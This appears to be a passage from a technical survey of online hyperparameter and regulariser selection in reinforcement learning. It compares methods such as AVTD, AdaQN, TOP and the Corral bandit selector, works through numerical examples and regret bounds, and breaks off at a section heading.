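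Regularisation may also make passive learning easier. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that training on a fixed data distribution is unstable "without strong explicit regularization or additional inductive bias", and every agent in AVTD's main experiment had a regulariser. The logged-data experiments behind AVTD are also encouraging, because the agents learned entirely from another agent's transitions and the regularisers often improved their returns.

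Agents with different hyperparameters can also benefit from sharing data. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (2019) reports that sharing made hyperparameter searches on 57 Atari games more efficient.

However, the agents in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* mixed their own recent experience into their training and used a trust region, a rule that limits learning from data too unlike the agent's own behaviour. AVTD has neither safeguard. Mixing in more of an agent's own data may not be enough by itself, since Lin and colleagues drew at least half of each agent's training data from its own transitions on Atari and saw no improvement. But each of their agents still generated only a tenth of the data, so it was reusing a small sample more often.

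Passive learning did not ruin AVTD's chosen agents, which often matched the best regulariser trained alone. But the objection complicates the comparison with random selection. Under random choice, each of the five agents generates only 20% of the data it learns from, whereas a settled AVTD agent generates 92%. Some of AVTD's advantage may therefore come from letting one agent act most of the time, whichever agent it is. Lin and colleagues list AVTD among the methods that switch agents at every step, and leave discussion of these methods to future work.

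### Scores measured against different targets

The shared buffer gives all agents the same rewards, but each agent still computes its own targets. Agent i's score is the average, over the held-out transitions, of

(r + γQ̄ᵢ(s′, a′ᵢ) − Qᵢ(s, a))²

where Q̄ᵢ is the slowly moving copy of its own critic and a′ᵢ is an action from its own policy. A low score can therefore mean that the predictions are good or that the targets are easy to predict.

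Suppose every step earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the true value is 100 everywhere. A critic that outputs 0 for every state and action has a target of 1 and a squared TD error of 1. A second critic is right on average, but its predictions and the values in its targets have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3. Its mean squared TD error is 9 + 0.99² × 9, or about 17.8. AVTD would choose the first critic, although its values are off by 100 and the second critic's are typically off by 3.

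This example is extreme, because a critic stuck at 0 has failed to fit even the rewards, and ordinary training would move it upwards. AVTD's agents also share a discount factor and a network size, which should keep their values on roughly the same scale. Weight decay could shrink a critic's outputs, but Li and colleagues did not apply it to the last layer, so the network can still produce large values. The problem would be more serious if the agents used pessimism penalties of different strengths, because these change the targets directly. *Adaptive q-Network* (Vincent et al., 2025) avoids the mismatch by giving all the candidate networks one shared target.

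### Why AVTD has no regret bound

Li and colleagues relate AVTD to theoretical work on online model selection but prove no regret bound for it. The main obstacle is that regret measures lost reward, and AVTD never uses reward to compare agents. A bound would need the extra assumption that the agent with the lowest validation TD error also has a nearly optimal policy. The two-step task with "walk" and "jump" shows how this assumption can fail, since the agent whose critic had no error on the held-out data had the policy that earned nothing.

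Data sharing is a separate obstacle because an agent's regret after n plays no longer depends on that agent alone. In AVTD, an agent that has hardly acted may have made a million updates, and its progress depends on which other agents acted and what they tried. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) considers letting one base agent learn from another's trajectories through importance sampling, which reweights the data to correct for the difference between their policies, but leaves the theoretical analysis to future work.

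AVTD can also change the acting agent at any step, while the usual theory for episodic tasks assumes one learner acts for the whole episode. Even when one agent has the lowest error throughout a 1,000-step episode, the others take about 80 of the actions. The episode's return then comes from a mixture of policies, so it is not a clean measure of any one agent's performance.

The constant 10% of random choice would cause trouble even if all this were solved. Suppose that AVTD chose one agent per episode and always identified the best one correctly. Let that agent earn 10 per episode, the most that any policy can earn, while the other four earn 6 and never improve. A random pick selects one of the worse agents with probability 4/5 and then loses 4, so the expected loss per episode is

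0.1 × 4/5 × 4 = 0.32

The regret is 320 after 1,000 episodes, 3,200 after 10,000 and 32,000 after 100,000. It grows linearly, so the average loss per episode never falls. If the probability of a random pick in episode t were 1/√t instead of 0.1, the regret in this example would grow with the square root of the number of episodes, reaching about 640 after 10,000.

The loss from random choice may matter little in practice. A million steps on DeepMind Control is only 1,000 episodes, over which the loss in the example is 3.2% of the attainable reward. The loss would also disappear if the shared data eventually made all five agents equally good. Li and colleagues measured returns in separate evaluation runs without exploration, so their learning curves show how good the learned policies were but leave out the reward lost during training. A regret bound would cover that lost reward, which matters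 when the agent does useful work while it learns.

### Selecting on return with shared data

*Collaborative Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues, 2019) had earlier introduced CERL, a system that also shares data among learners but chooses among them by return. CERL trains four agents with TD3, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy. The agents differ only in their discount factors, which are 0.9, 0.99, 0.997 and 0.9995. Validation TD error would be a poor way to compare them, because a steady reward of 1 per step has a discounted value of 10 for the first agent and 2,000 for the last. Undiscounted episode returns are on the same scale for all four.

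CERL assigns whole episodes to the learners, ten at a time. It scores learner i by

vᵢ + c√(log H / yᵢ)

where vᵢ is a running average of the learner's returns, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, yᵢ is the number of episodes it has run, and H is the total number run by all learners. The second term raises the score of learners with few episodes, and c sets how much this counts. CERL turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next ten assignments from them. It also keeps a population of policies that it evolves by mutation and recombination. These policies add their experience to the shared buffer, and CERL periodically copies the learners into the population.

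Combining learners helped most on Humanoid, where CERL reached a return of about 4,700 within a million steps, averaged over five seeds. All four TD3 agents failed there when trained alone, and so did a version of CERL with a single learner. On three of the four other tasks, TD3 with a discount factor of 0.99 worked well alone and learned faster than CERL.

It is less clear how much the selection itself contributed. Khadka and colleagues write that CERL generally preferred the 0.99 learner, but in their figures it received the most episodes on only two of five tasks. On Hopper and Walker2d, the 0.997 learner received slightly more, although 0.99 was the better setting when the agents trained alone. No learner received more than 36% of the episodes on any task. On Humanoid, CERL still learned the task when they changed c to give much more or much less exploration among learners, but it needed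 more data. This suggests that CERL could learn the task because the learners shared experience, and that selection made learning faster.

CERL avoids two of AVTD's obstacles to a regret bound, since it compares learners by reward and lets each one finish its episodes. But its scoring rule comes from bandit problems with fixed average rewards, and its learners keep changing and train on one another's data. Theorists typically bound a selector's regret in terms of how well its base learners would do alone. All four of CERL's learners failed alone on Humanoid, so such a bound would have been too weak to imply that they could succeed together.

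## Adaptive Q-Network and methods that adjust a single learner's penalty

AVTD's agents share data but compute their own targets, which makes their errors hard to compare. Adaptive Q-Network (AdaQN) instead trains several networks against one shared target. Other methods keep a single agent and adjust its penalty during training. However, the more the alternatives share, the harder it is to define how well each would have done alone, and a regret guarantee compares the selector with that standalone performance.

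### One target for several networks

The simplest version of AdaQN builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm for tasks with a small set of discrete actions. DQN has no actor. Apart from occasional random moves, it takes the action with the highest Q-value, and it computes its targets from a frozen copy of the network that it refreshes at intervals. Vincent et al. replace the single network with K networks that differ in settings such as learning rate, optimiser or size. Training repeats these steps:

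1. One of the networks picks an action, and the transition goes into a shared replay buffer.
2. For each batch, AdaQN computes a single target, y = r + γ max Q̄(s′, a′), where Q̄ is the frozen network and the maximum is over the actions a′.
3. Every network takes a gradient step towards y with its own settings. AdaQN adds the network's squared error, (y − Q_k(s, a))², to a running total.
4. After a fixed number of steps, the network with the lowest total becomes the new frozen network, and all the totals return to zero.

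The latest winner usually picks the actions in step 1, but sometimes a randomly chosen network does, so that the others also learn from their own actions. The probability of using a randomly chosen network falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run, whereas in AVTD it stays at 0.1.

The SAC version, AdaSAC, selects among K critics that share one actor, so no critic has its own policy. SAC takes the minimum of two critics' values, and AdaSAC uses the two critics with the lowest recent errors for this. These two critics usually train the actor as well.

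A shared target makes the errors comparable because a critic can't lower its error by making its target less variable. In the earlier example of the good and bad states, the blurred critic had a lower error than the true Q-function because each supplied its own targets. If the true Q-function supplies the target for both, the mean squared errors are 10.1 for the true Q-function and 12.1 for the blurred critic. If the blurred critic supplies it, they are 3.6 and 5.6. The true Q-function's error is 2 lower in both cases because the variance of the target adds the same amount to both errors.

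A shared target can still be wrong. In the two-step task with "walk" and "jump", critic A's estimate for the untried jump was 10. If A is the frozen network, the target for the first step is 9, which A fits exactly, while the nearly correct critic B is off by 8.2. If B is the frozen network, the target is 0.9 and B has a much smaller error than A. Whichever critic supplies the target therefore keeps being selected until the agent tries the jump, and training pulls the other critic towards it in the meantime.

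### What the theory covers

Vincent et al. justify their rule with a theorem from Amir-massoud Farahmand's 2011 doctoral thesis. Let Q_i be the frozen network after the i-th target update, and ΓQ the average target computed from a network Q. The theorem bounds the gap between the final policy's value and the best possible value by a constant plus a term that grows with the errors ‖ΓQ_{i−1} − Q_i‖, summed over all updates. Choosing the network closest to the current target makes the latest error as small as possible with the K networks.

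This is a reason to expect the rule to work, but it doesn't prove that the rule finds the best settings. Each choice also determines the next target, so choosing the smallest error now can lead to larger errors later. Reducing an upper bound doesn't always reduce the gap itself. The theorem also covers only the policy at the end of training, so it doesn't bound regret, which is the reward lost along the way.

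Vincent et al. also prove that the loss AdaQN can measure ranks the networks in the same order as the true error if, for every state and action in the data, the sampled targets average to their true mean. This condition always holds in a deterministic environment. In a random environment with continuous states, the agent rarely visits the same state twice, so the condition holds only approximately unless the data are unlimited.

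The proof also assumes that the loss covers the whole buffer, whereas AdaQN sums losses on the batches used to train the networks. Using this training error to choose among regularisers is a problem because a network with dropout or weight decay usually fits its training targets less closely, even when it predicts better on new data. For example, AVTD chose the unregularised agent on fish-swim when it used training error. Scoring AdaQN's networks on held-out transitions, still against the shared target, might avoid this bias, but Vincent et al. did not test it. Their experiments used at most one update per environment step, so overfitting was less of a risk than at AVTD's higher update ratios.

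The last theoretical result is that AdaQN converges to the optimal Q-function when each network is a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair. The proof requires only that the choice of network depend on past data. It would also apply to a rule that always picks the network with the highest loss, so it can't show that picking the lowest one helps. With neural networks, the highest-loss rule did much worse than the lowest-loss rule on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and as badly as the worst single network.

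### What the experiments found

The table summarises the main experiments. Vincent et al. used 20 seeds on Lunar Lander, nine on MuJoCo and five on Atari. They measured the final return and the area under the learning curve, which also reflects how fast the agent learns.

| Tasks | Networks | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 4 | Layer width, from 25 to 200 units | Larger area than any single DQN |
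| Six MuJoCo tasks | 16 | Learning rate, optimiser, critic size and activation function | Larger area than all 16 single SAC agents; higher final return than 13 |
| Three Atari games | 3 | Activation function, architecture or one optimiser setting | About equal to the best single DQN |
| Two Atari games | 5 | Discount factor, from 0.985 to 0.995 | About equal to tuning the factor by gradient |
| Six Atari games | 5, modified during training | Architecture, optimiser, loss, activation function and learning rate | Level with random search after 40 million frames, ahead before 100 million |

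On MuJoCo, AdaSAC matched the final performance of SAC with its default settings in less than half the environment steps. It also needed about a tenth of the steps of a grid search, mainly because the search requires 16 separate runs. On Hopper and Walker2d, AdaSAC had a better area under the curve than every individual agent, even though it mostly selected settings that did badly alone. A selector that can switch settings during training can therefore outperform the best fixed setting.

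When the candidates differed only in network size, learning rate or optimiser, a version of AdaSAC that picked its target at random did about as well as the standard version, which selects by loss. With all 16 combinations, random selection did slightly better on HalfCheetah, although standard AdaSAC was ahead overall. Selection by loss helped most when one candidate was poor, as with the 25-unit network on Lunar Lander and one of the activation functions on MuJoCo. Selection by loss may therefore be better at avoiding bad candidates than at ranking good ones.

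None of these experiments compared dropout, layer normalisation or resets. The closest was the comparison of optimisers, where the best candidate was AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdaSAC matched it, but so did random selection.

When Vincent et al. experimented with discount factors, which change the target itself, they trained each network with its own factor but scored them all with a factor of 0.99. Comparing pessimism penalties by loss would need a similar reference level, and the choice of level could decide which penalty wins, since a target with little pessimism favours networks trained with little pessimism. Comparing penalties by return avoids this problem because it needs no reference level.

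### Setting pessimism with a bandit

An earlier method used returns to set the pessimism of a single agent. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a bandit algorithm to TD3. Their method, TOP, has two critics and computes targets from

mean of the two estimates + βσ

where σ measures how much the critics disagree. A negative β is pessimistic here, the reverse of the sign convention used so far. TOP has two candidate values, −1 and 0. If the critics estimate 90 and 110, then σ is about 14, so the target uses 100 when β is 0 and 86 when β is −1. TD3's usual minimum would give 90. Moskovitz and colleagues call β = 0 optimistic because the critics' average tends to be too high.

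TOP draws one value of β before each episode and uses it in every update of the critics and the actor during that episode. Each value has a weight w(β), and TOP draws it with probability p(β) proportional to exp(w(β)). After episode m, it changes only the weight of the value it used:

w(β) ← w(β) + η (R_m − R_{m−1}) / p(β)

Here R_m is the episode's return and η is a step size of 0.1. Dividing by p(β) gives a rarely chosen value a larger update when it is chosen. If the two values are equally likely and the return rises by 10 in an episode with β = 0, the weight of β = 0 grows by 0.1 × 10 / 0.5 = 2, and its probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the rewards were ten times as large, the probability would jump to almost 100%. Moskovitz and colleagues do not describe rescaling the returns, and they used the same step size on every task.

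TOP was tested on seven MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds. Besides adjusting the penalty, TOP trains its critics to predict the distribution of returns instead of only the mean, so the table shows the effects of these two changes separately for five of the tasks. The scores are average returns after a million steps.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 with the bandit | TD3 with distributional critics | Both (TOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
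| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 12,477 | 11,170 | 13,144 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 6,096 | 5,642 | 6,336 |
| Walker2d | 4,412 | 4,832 | 4,560 | 5,111 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,458 | 3,392 | 3,688 |
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,445 | 5,003 | 5,899 |

The bandit raised the average on all seven tasks, with or without distributional critics, although the gains over plain TD3 on Hopper and Humanoid were tiny. Some of the improvement may come from using a less pessimistic target part of the time, and Moskovitz and colleagues report no control that chose β at random. They compared TOP with fixed values of β on two tasks. The optimistic value was better on HalfCheetah and the pessimistic one on Hopper, and TOP matched the better value on each. They also state in an appendix that TOP beat both fixed values on Ant, but the plot they cite shows only HalfCheetah and Hopper.

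Of six DeepMind Control tasks with camera images as input, TOP had the best average among the published methods on one after 100,000 steps and on five after 500,000 steps.

TOP needs only one agent, which generates all of its own data, so it avoids most of the passive learning that affects AVTD. But both values of β act on the same networks. If an episode with β = −1 corrects an overestimate and the return rises two episodes later, the β in use at that point gets the credit. A bad choice of β also damages the agent's only critics. Moskovitz and colleagues took the idea from theoretical work on selecting among learning algorithms but concede that a precise guarantee may be impossible for their setting. They suggest tuning other regularisers online as future work.

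### Tuning a penalty weight by gradient

A bandit can choose only among the penalty weights on its list. Gradient descent can adjust a weight λ continuously, but it needs an objective for λ other than the training loss. If the training loss is L(θ) + λP(θ) and the penalty P is never negative, the derivative with respect to λ is P(θ), so every step on that loss would lower λ until the penalty disappears.

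Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, adjust a pessimism weight so that the critics' targets are right on average. Their penalty is this weight times the average gap between the critics' estimates. They assume that the critics are unbiased on the actions in the replay buffer, so they raise the weight when the targets are above the critics' predictions on average and lower it when the targets are below. On Humanoid, SAC with this penalty reached a return of 5,000 in under 100,000 steps, more than nine times faster than ordinary SAC.

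The assumption can fail, as in the earlier example of a critic that overestimates every value by 100. The targets there are 1 below the predictions, so the rule would reduce the pessimism even though the values are already far too high.

A second possible objective is a limit that the agent must respect. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to tolerate small errors in their observations, such as sensor noise or deliberate tampering. Existing methods penalise a policy if small changes to the observation alter its behaviour, and they fix the weight λ in advance. Andam and colleagues instead set the largest loss of return, Δ, that they will accept under the worst such change. The agent estimates an upper bound C on that loss from each new batch of experience and updates

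λ ← max(0, λ + ν(C − Δ))

where ν is a step size. In constrained optimisation, λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and the usual fixed penalty is the special case in which it never changes. Suppose the agent earns 4,000 and the tolerance is 20%, so Δ is 800. If C is 1,000, λ rises by 200ν. If C later falls to 700, λ drops by 100ν. The limit isn't strict in practice, because the implementation omits a term from the bound and estimates its constants from the observed data.

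The table compares a fixed weight with an adjusted one for the same type of penalty. The scores are returns under the most damaging of three families of attack, after a search over 2,328 attackers for each method and task.

| Task | Fixed weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,796 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 1,129 | 1,074 |
| Walker2d | 401 | 3,866 |

The adjustment added about 19 minutes to a training run of 2.2 hours. It removes the need to choose λ, but the user has to choose a tolerance instead. Of the three tolerances that Andam and colleagues tried, the best was 50% on HalfCheetah, 20% on Hopper and 10% on Walker2d. The scores in the table use the best tolerance for each task. On Walker2d, the return under one family of attack fell from 4,858 with a tolerance of 10% to 1,679 with 50%.

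The multiplier also cannot choose between types of penalty. Andam and colleagues trained separate agents to apply their method to a second penalty, which did better than the first on Hopper and Walker2d but worse on HalfCheetah. The gradient shows whether the current penalty should be a little stronger or weaker to meet its objective, but not how the agent would have performed with layer normalisation or periodic resets. An agent could have several penalties with a weight for each, but each weight would respond to its own limit, not to how much its penalty improved the return.

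The most direct objective is the return. Meta-gradient methods differentiate the return after an update with respect to the settings used in that update. Tang and Choromanski (2020), in *Online Hyper-parameter Tuning in Off-policy Learning via Evolutionary Strategies*, point out that this is hard off-policy, where the updates minimise substitutes for the return such as the Bellman error, and that it doesn't extend readily to discrete choices. Their alternative trains several agents with different settings on a shared buffer and shifts probability towards the settings that produce higher returns. For discrete choices, it keeps one agent per option, so it needs the parallel learners that single-agent methods are meant to avoid.

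The designs differ in what their alternatives share. When the alternatives share weights, every past choice affects the current networks, so the run has no separate base learners with regrets to compare in a theorem.

| Design | Data | Target | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVTD | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| AdaQN with DQN | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| AdaQN with SAC | Shared | Shared | One actor, separate critics |
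| TOP | Shared | Changes with β | Shared |
| Penalty weight tuned by gradient | Shared | Changes if the penalty is part of it | Shared |

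## Corral: choosing between bandit algorithms with importance-weighted feedback

A regret guarantee for a selector needs separate base learners, because it compares the selector with how each would have performed alone. *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) studies this form of selection. Its base learners are bandit algorithms, which make a decision in each round and observe only that decision's loss. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so an episode's return would have to be rescaled to that range and subtracted from 1 to serve as a loss. The selector, Corral, aims to do almost as well as the best base learner would have done if it had run alone and received feedback in every round.

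Matching how well a learner would do alone is harder than matching how well the learners do during the run. A learner that rarely acts gets little feedback, so it may do much worse under a selector than it would alone.

### Starvation

Suppose learner A has a loss of 0.4 on every play, while learner B has a loss of 0.8 on its first 500 plays and 0.1 on every later one. If each ran alone for 10,000 rounds, A's total loss would be 4,000 and B's would be 1,350.

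An ordinary bandit algorithm can abandon B before B improves. EXP3, a standard example, gives each option a probability proportional to exp(−η × its estimated total loss), where the learning rate η sets how strongly losses count. If η = 0.014 and every estimate equals its average, B's probability falls to about 1 in 73,000 by round 2,000, and EXP3 plays B only about 120 times in the whole run. EXP3 ends with a total loss of about 4,050, three times what B would have lost alone. EXP3's usual guarantee still holds, because it covers only the losses that A and B had during this run, in which B never got past its bad phase.

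A minimum probability for every learner prevents this starvation, but it also forces the selector to keep playing bad learners. Agarwal and colleagues point out that earlier selectors of this kind had regret of order T^(2/3), even when the base learners' own regret was of order √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

### A case in which every selector fails

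With some base learners, no selector can succeed. Agarwal and colleagues prove this with four actions and two learners. Learner 1 uses only actions 1 and 2, and learner 2 uses only actions 3 and 4. There are two possible environments:

- In environment 1, actions 1 and 2 have losses of 0.1 and 0.2, in random order, and actions 3 and 4 have losses of 0.3 and 0.4, also in random order.
- In environment 2, the two pairs of actions swap losses.

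Learner 1 tries action 1 in the first round. If the loss is 0.1 or 0.3, action 1 is the better of its pair, and the learner repeats it forever. If the loss is 0.2 or 0.4, it switches permanently to action 2. After any other feedback, it chooses between its two actions at random for the rest of the run. Learner 2 does the same with actions 3 and 4.

Each learner has a regret of at most 0.1 when it runs alone in the environment that suits it, however long the run. A selector doesn't know which environment it faces, so in at least one of them it picks the wrong learner in round 1 with a probability of at least 1/2. The right learner then gets no valid result from its only test. It chooses at random from then on and loses an extra 0.05 per round on average, or about 500 over 10,000 rounds. Switching back to the wrong learner would increase the regret further, so the regret is linear whatever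 the selector does.

Agarwal and colleagues exclude such learners with a stability condition involving importance-weighted losses. When the selector picks a learner with probability p and observes a loss ℓ, it reports ℓ/p to that learner and 0 to the others. A loss of 0.5 observed with probability 0.1 therefore becomes 5 in one round out of ten and 0 in the rest. The average is still 0.5, but the mean square rises from 0.25 to 2.5.

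Let R(T) be a learner's solo regret and ρ the largest value of 1/p during the run. The learner is stable with exponent a if its regret on the importance-weighted losses is at most

E[ρ^a] × R(T)

for any sequence of probabilities. Most reasonable algorithms can reach a = 1 if they rescale their losses. Agarwal and colleagues prove smaller exponents for seven algorithms: 1/2 for those with regret of order √T, 1/3 for T^(2/3) and 1/4 for T^(3/4).

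Slower learning alone would produce roughly the exponent 1/2. A learner with regret d√n after n plays loses about d/√n per play. If the selector picks it with probability p, it gets about pT plays in T rounds. Following its decisions in all T rounds would then give regret of about T × d/√(pT), which is √(1/p) times the regret d√T it would have if run alone.

Many algorithms need changes to become stable. UCB, for example, adds an uncertainty bonus to each action's average reward, and the standard bonus assumes rewards between 0 and 1. *Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms* (Arora, Marinov and Mohri, 2020) shows that UCB is stable with exponent 1/2 if the bonus grows with √ρ, plus a smaller correction.

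### How Corral works

Corral starts with equal probabilities. Every learner has the same initial learning rate η and a threshold of 2M, where M is the number of learners. Each round has five steps:

1. Every learner proposes a decision. Corral draws one learner according to the current probabilities and plays its decision.
2. The chosen learner receives its loss divided by its probability, and the others receive 0.
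3. Corral updates each probability through 1/pᵢ ← 1/pᵢ + ηᵢ(ℓᵢ − z), where ℓᵢ is the loss from step 2 and z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
4. It mixes in a uniform choice with weight 1/T, so that no probability reaches 0.
5. If 1/pᵢ now exceeds learner i's threshold, Corral sets the threshold to 2/pᵢ and multiplies ηᵢ by e^(1/ln T).

Step 3 is called the log-barrier update, after a penalty of −ln pᵢ/ηᵢ that grows to infinity as pᵢ approaches 0. Under this update, 1/pᵢ grows in proportion to a learner's excess loss, whereas under EXP3 it grows exponentially. In the slow-starter example, the log-barrier update with a fixed rate of 0.014 would give B its 500 plays after about 4,200 rounds, and B's probability would still be 4% at that point.

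B's total loss would then take another 5,600 rounds to catch up with A's, and the run would be nearly over. Step 5 speeds up the recovery, because a higher learning rate gives more weight to B's later, lower losses than to its earlier ones. Each learner's rate can rise at most log₂ T times and by less than a factor of 5 in total. *Rate-adaptive model selection over a collection of black-box contextual bandit algorithms* (2020) attributes Corral's protection against starvation to both the gentle updates and the rising rates.

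As an example, take one round with two learners, A and B, where T is 10,000 and η is 0.1. This η is larger than the theory suggests, but it makes the changes visible. A has probability 0.74 and B has 0.26, so 1/p for B is 3.85, just under its threshold of 4. Corral draws B, whose decision has a loss of 0.8.

- B receives a loss of 0.8/0.26 = 3.08, and A receives 0.
- The probabilities add up to 1 when z is 0.311. For B, 1/p becomes 3.85 + 0.1 × (3.08 − 0.311) = 4.12, so its probability falls to 0.243. A's rises to 0.757.
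- Since 4.12 exceeds 4, B's threshold becomes 8.2 and its learning rate rises from 0.1 to 0.111.

EXP3 with the same learning rate would have cut B's probability to 0.205. If Corral had drawn A instead, with a loss of 0.4, B's probability would have risen slightly, to 0.263.

### The regret bound and the choice of learning rate

Agarwal and colleagues split Corral's regret into two parts, its loss relative to learner i's proposals and learner i's own regret during the run. For every stable learner i, the total is at most

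O(M ln T/η + Tη) − E[ρ]/(40 η ln T) + E[ρ^a] × R(T)

where ρ is now the learner's final threshold, which is at least as large as any 1/pᵢ in the run. The first two terms are the usual price of a bandit algorithm. The last is the learner's solo regret, inflated by starvation.

The negative term comes from the rising learning rate. By the time 1/pᵢ has grown to ρ, learner i's total loss exceeds the others', and therefore Corral's, by about ρ/η. If learner i then improves, its higher learning rate restores its probability before it has made up the whole difference, so Corral's total loss remains lower by roughly ρ/(η ln T).

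For a learner with a = 1/2, this lead limits the damage from starvation. The sum of the last two terms is largest when √ρ = 20 η ln T × R(T), so for any ρ,

√ρ × R(T) − ρ/(40 η ln T) ≤ 10 η ln T × R(T)²

The right-hand side doesn't depend on ρ, so the bound holds however small the learner's probability becomes. *Model selection for contextual bandits* (2019) uses the same cancellation and points out that choosing η remains a problem.

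If the solo regret is d√T, the bound is of order M/η + ηd²T, ignoring logarithms and a smaller term. Setting η = 1/√T, which doesn't require knowing d, gives (M + d²)√T. If d is known, η = 1/(d√T) gives order d√T for a fixed number of learners. The table shows M/η + ηd²T for two learners, one with d = 2 and one with d = 20.

| Learning rate | Bound from the learner with d = 2 | Bound from the learner with d = 20 |
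|---|---|---|
| 1/√T (untuned) | 6√T | 402√T |
| 1/(2√T) (tuned to d = 2) | 6√T | 204√T |
| 1/(20√T) (tuned to d = 20) | 40√T | 60√T |
| Solo regret | 2√T | 20√T |

The theorem covers all stable learners at once, so the smaller bound in each row applies if both learners compete with the same best policy. The larger bound matters when only the slower learner can find that policy. Tuning for this case reduces the slower learner's bound from 402√T to 60√T, but raises the faster learner's bound almost sevenfold.

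This choice is a serious obstacle for regularised agents. Nobody knows in advance the regret coefficient of a SAC agent with dropout on a new task, and measuring it would take the separate training runs that online selection is meant to avoid. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Pareto Optimal Model Selection in Linear Bandits*, prove that no selector for linear bandits can entirely avoid the loss from not knowing the best model in advance.

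The constants are also large. With η = 1/√T, the starvation term is 10 ln T × d²√T. Over 1,000 episodes (a million steps on DeepMind Control), this term is about 2,200 even when d is 1, although the regret cannot exceed 1,000. For d = 10, it falls below T only after about 400 million rounds. Corral's actual regret may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that for runs of realistic length.

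Learners whose regret grows faster lose more under Corral. For any exponent a below 1, the starvation term is of order R(T)^(1/(1−a)) × η^(a/(1−a)). One of Agarwal and colleagues' applications combines a slow algorithm, which can search only a small set of policies, with a faster one that can search a larger set. Run alone, the two have regret of order √T and T^(2/3), respectively. With η of order 1/√T, Corral's regret is still of order √T against the best policy in the small set, and is of order T^(3/4) against the best in the larger one. Neither algorithm offers both guarantees by itself.

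### Ordinary rewards for the base learners

In the original Corral, each base learner must handle losses that jump between 0 and large values, so each needs its own modification and proof. *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues, 2020) removes this requirement for problems whose random distributions stay fixed over time. Only the selector uses importance weighting, so the base learners receive ordinary rewards, and they update only in rounds when the selector picks them.

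A learner that stands still can get stuck at a bad moment. Suppose it is about to explore a poor policy when its probability falls to 0.01. It will hold that policy for about 100 rounds on average, and the analysis charges it for what it would have played in each of them. Pacchiano and colleagues solve this with a wrapper around each learner that takes two steps whenever the selector picks it:

1. The learner plays its current policy and learns from the reward.
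2. The wrapper picks one of the learner's policies so far at random, plays it again, and reports this second reward to the selector.

The expected regret of the second step is the learner's average regret so far. For a learner with regret d√n after n plays, this average is at most about d/√n, which falls as n grows. A single bad policy therefore has little effect. However, the regret of the repeated plays is larger than the learner's own regret by a factor of about log T.

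Pacchiano and colleagues also analyse EXP3.P, a version of EXP3 that gives every learner a minimum probability of being chosen. The bounds below are for learners with regret d√T and omit logarithms and the number of learners.

| Selector | d known | d unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Corral | d√T | d²√T |
| EXP3.P | d^(2/3) T^(2/3) | d T^(2/3) |

When d is unknown, EXP3.P has the better bound if d exceeds T^(1/6), which is 10 for a million rounds. A minimum probability can therefore be reasonable when the best learner is slow. Unlike AVTD's constant 10% chance of choosing at random, the minimum in this analysis shrinks as the planned run gets longer, so it doesn't lead to linear regret.

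The wrapper still leaves the learning rate η to be chosen. In Pacchiano and colleagues' three experiments with Corral, η ranged from 1/√T to 20/√T.

### Variants based on Tsallis entropy

Corral's bound is never better than order √T, even if the best base learner has only logarithmic regret. Arora and colleagues improve on this for problems in which one learner alone has access to the best action. They replace the log barrier with Tsallis entropy, a penalty based on √p. Under this penalty, 1/p grows faster than under the log barrier but more slowly than under EXP3. The regret is at most of order

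Σ kᵢ (log T)⁵/Δᵢ + the best learner's solo regret

where the sum runs over the other learners, kᵢ is the number of actions available to learner i, and Δᵢ is the gap between its best action and the best action overall.

Arora and colleagues compared the two selectors on six bandit algorithms over a million rounds. With a gap of 0.2, their selector's regret grew logarithmically and Corral's grew like √T. With a gap of 0.02, both grew like √T. The bound is far too loose to explain the first result. With five actions and a gap of 0.2, it allows a regret of more than 12 million for each inferior learner, before constants, although the maximum possible regret is one million. The experiments also departed from the theory by never restarting the base learners.

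Regularised agents would often lack this gap. On tasks such as hopper-hop, several regularisers performed about equally well, and the bound becomes useless as Δᵢ approaches 0. Arora and colleagues give a second bound for this case, but it depends on the largest regret bound among the learners, so one slow learner can weaken it.

Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, show that the rising learning rates are unnecessary. In an equivalent form of Corral's update, each increase also subtracts an amount from the learner's estimated loss, and this subtraction is enough by itself. Their selector keeps one fixed learning rate and gives a learner such a credit when its probability reaches a new low. For a learner with solo regret R and stability exponent 1/2, the version with Tsallis entropy has a regret relative to that learner's proposals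 of at most

4√(2MT) + (2√M − E[√ρ]) × R

Adding the learner's own inflated regret, E[√ρ] × R, cancels the negative term exactly. The total is 4√(2MT) + 2√M × R, which has small constants and no logarithms. For five learners and 1,000 episodes, this is about 540 when d is 1, a meaningful but weak bound. When d is 10, it is about 1,800, again more than the maximum.

The user still has to supply R before the run. Foster and colleagues therefore consider this approach unsuitable for model selection in general. They apply it to a problem where the part of the regret that starvation inflates is the same for every learner. *Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) does something similar, combining Corral's log barrier with a fixed learning rate and a bonus for rarely chosen learners.

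### Importance-weighted rewards in a deep agent

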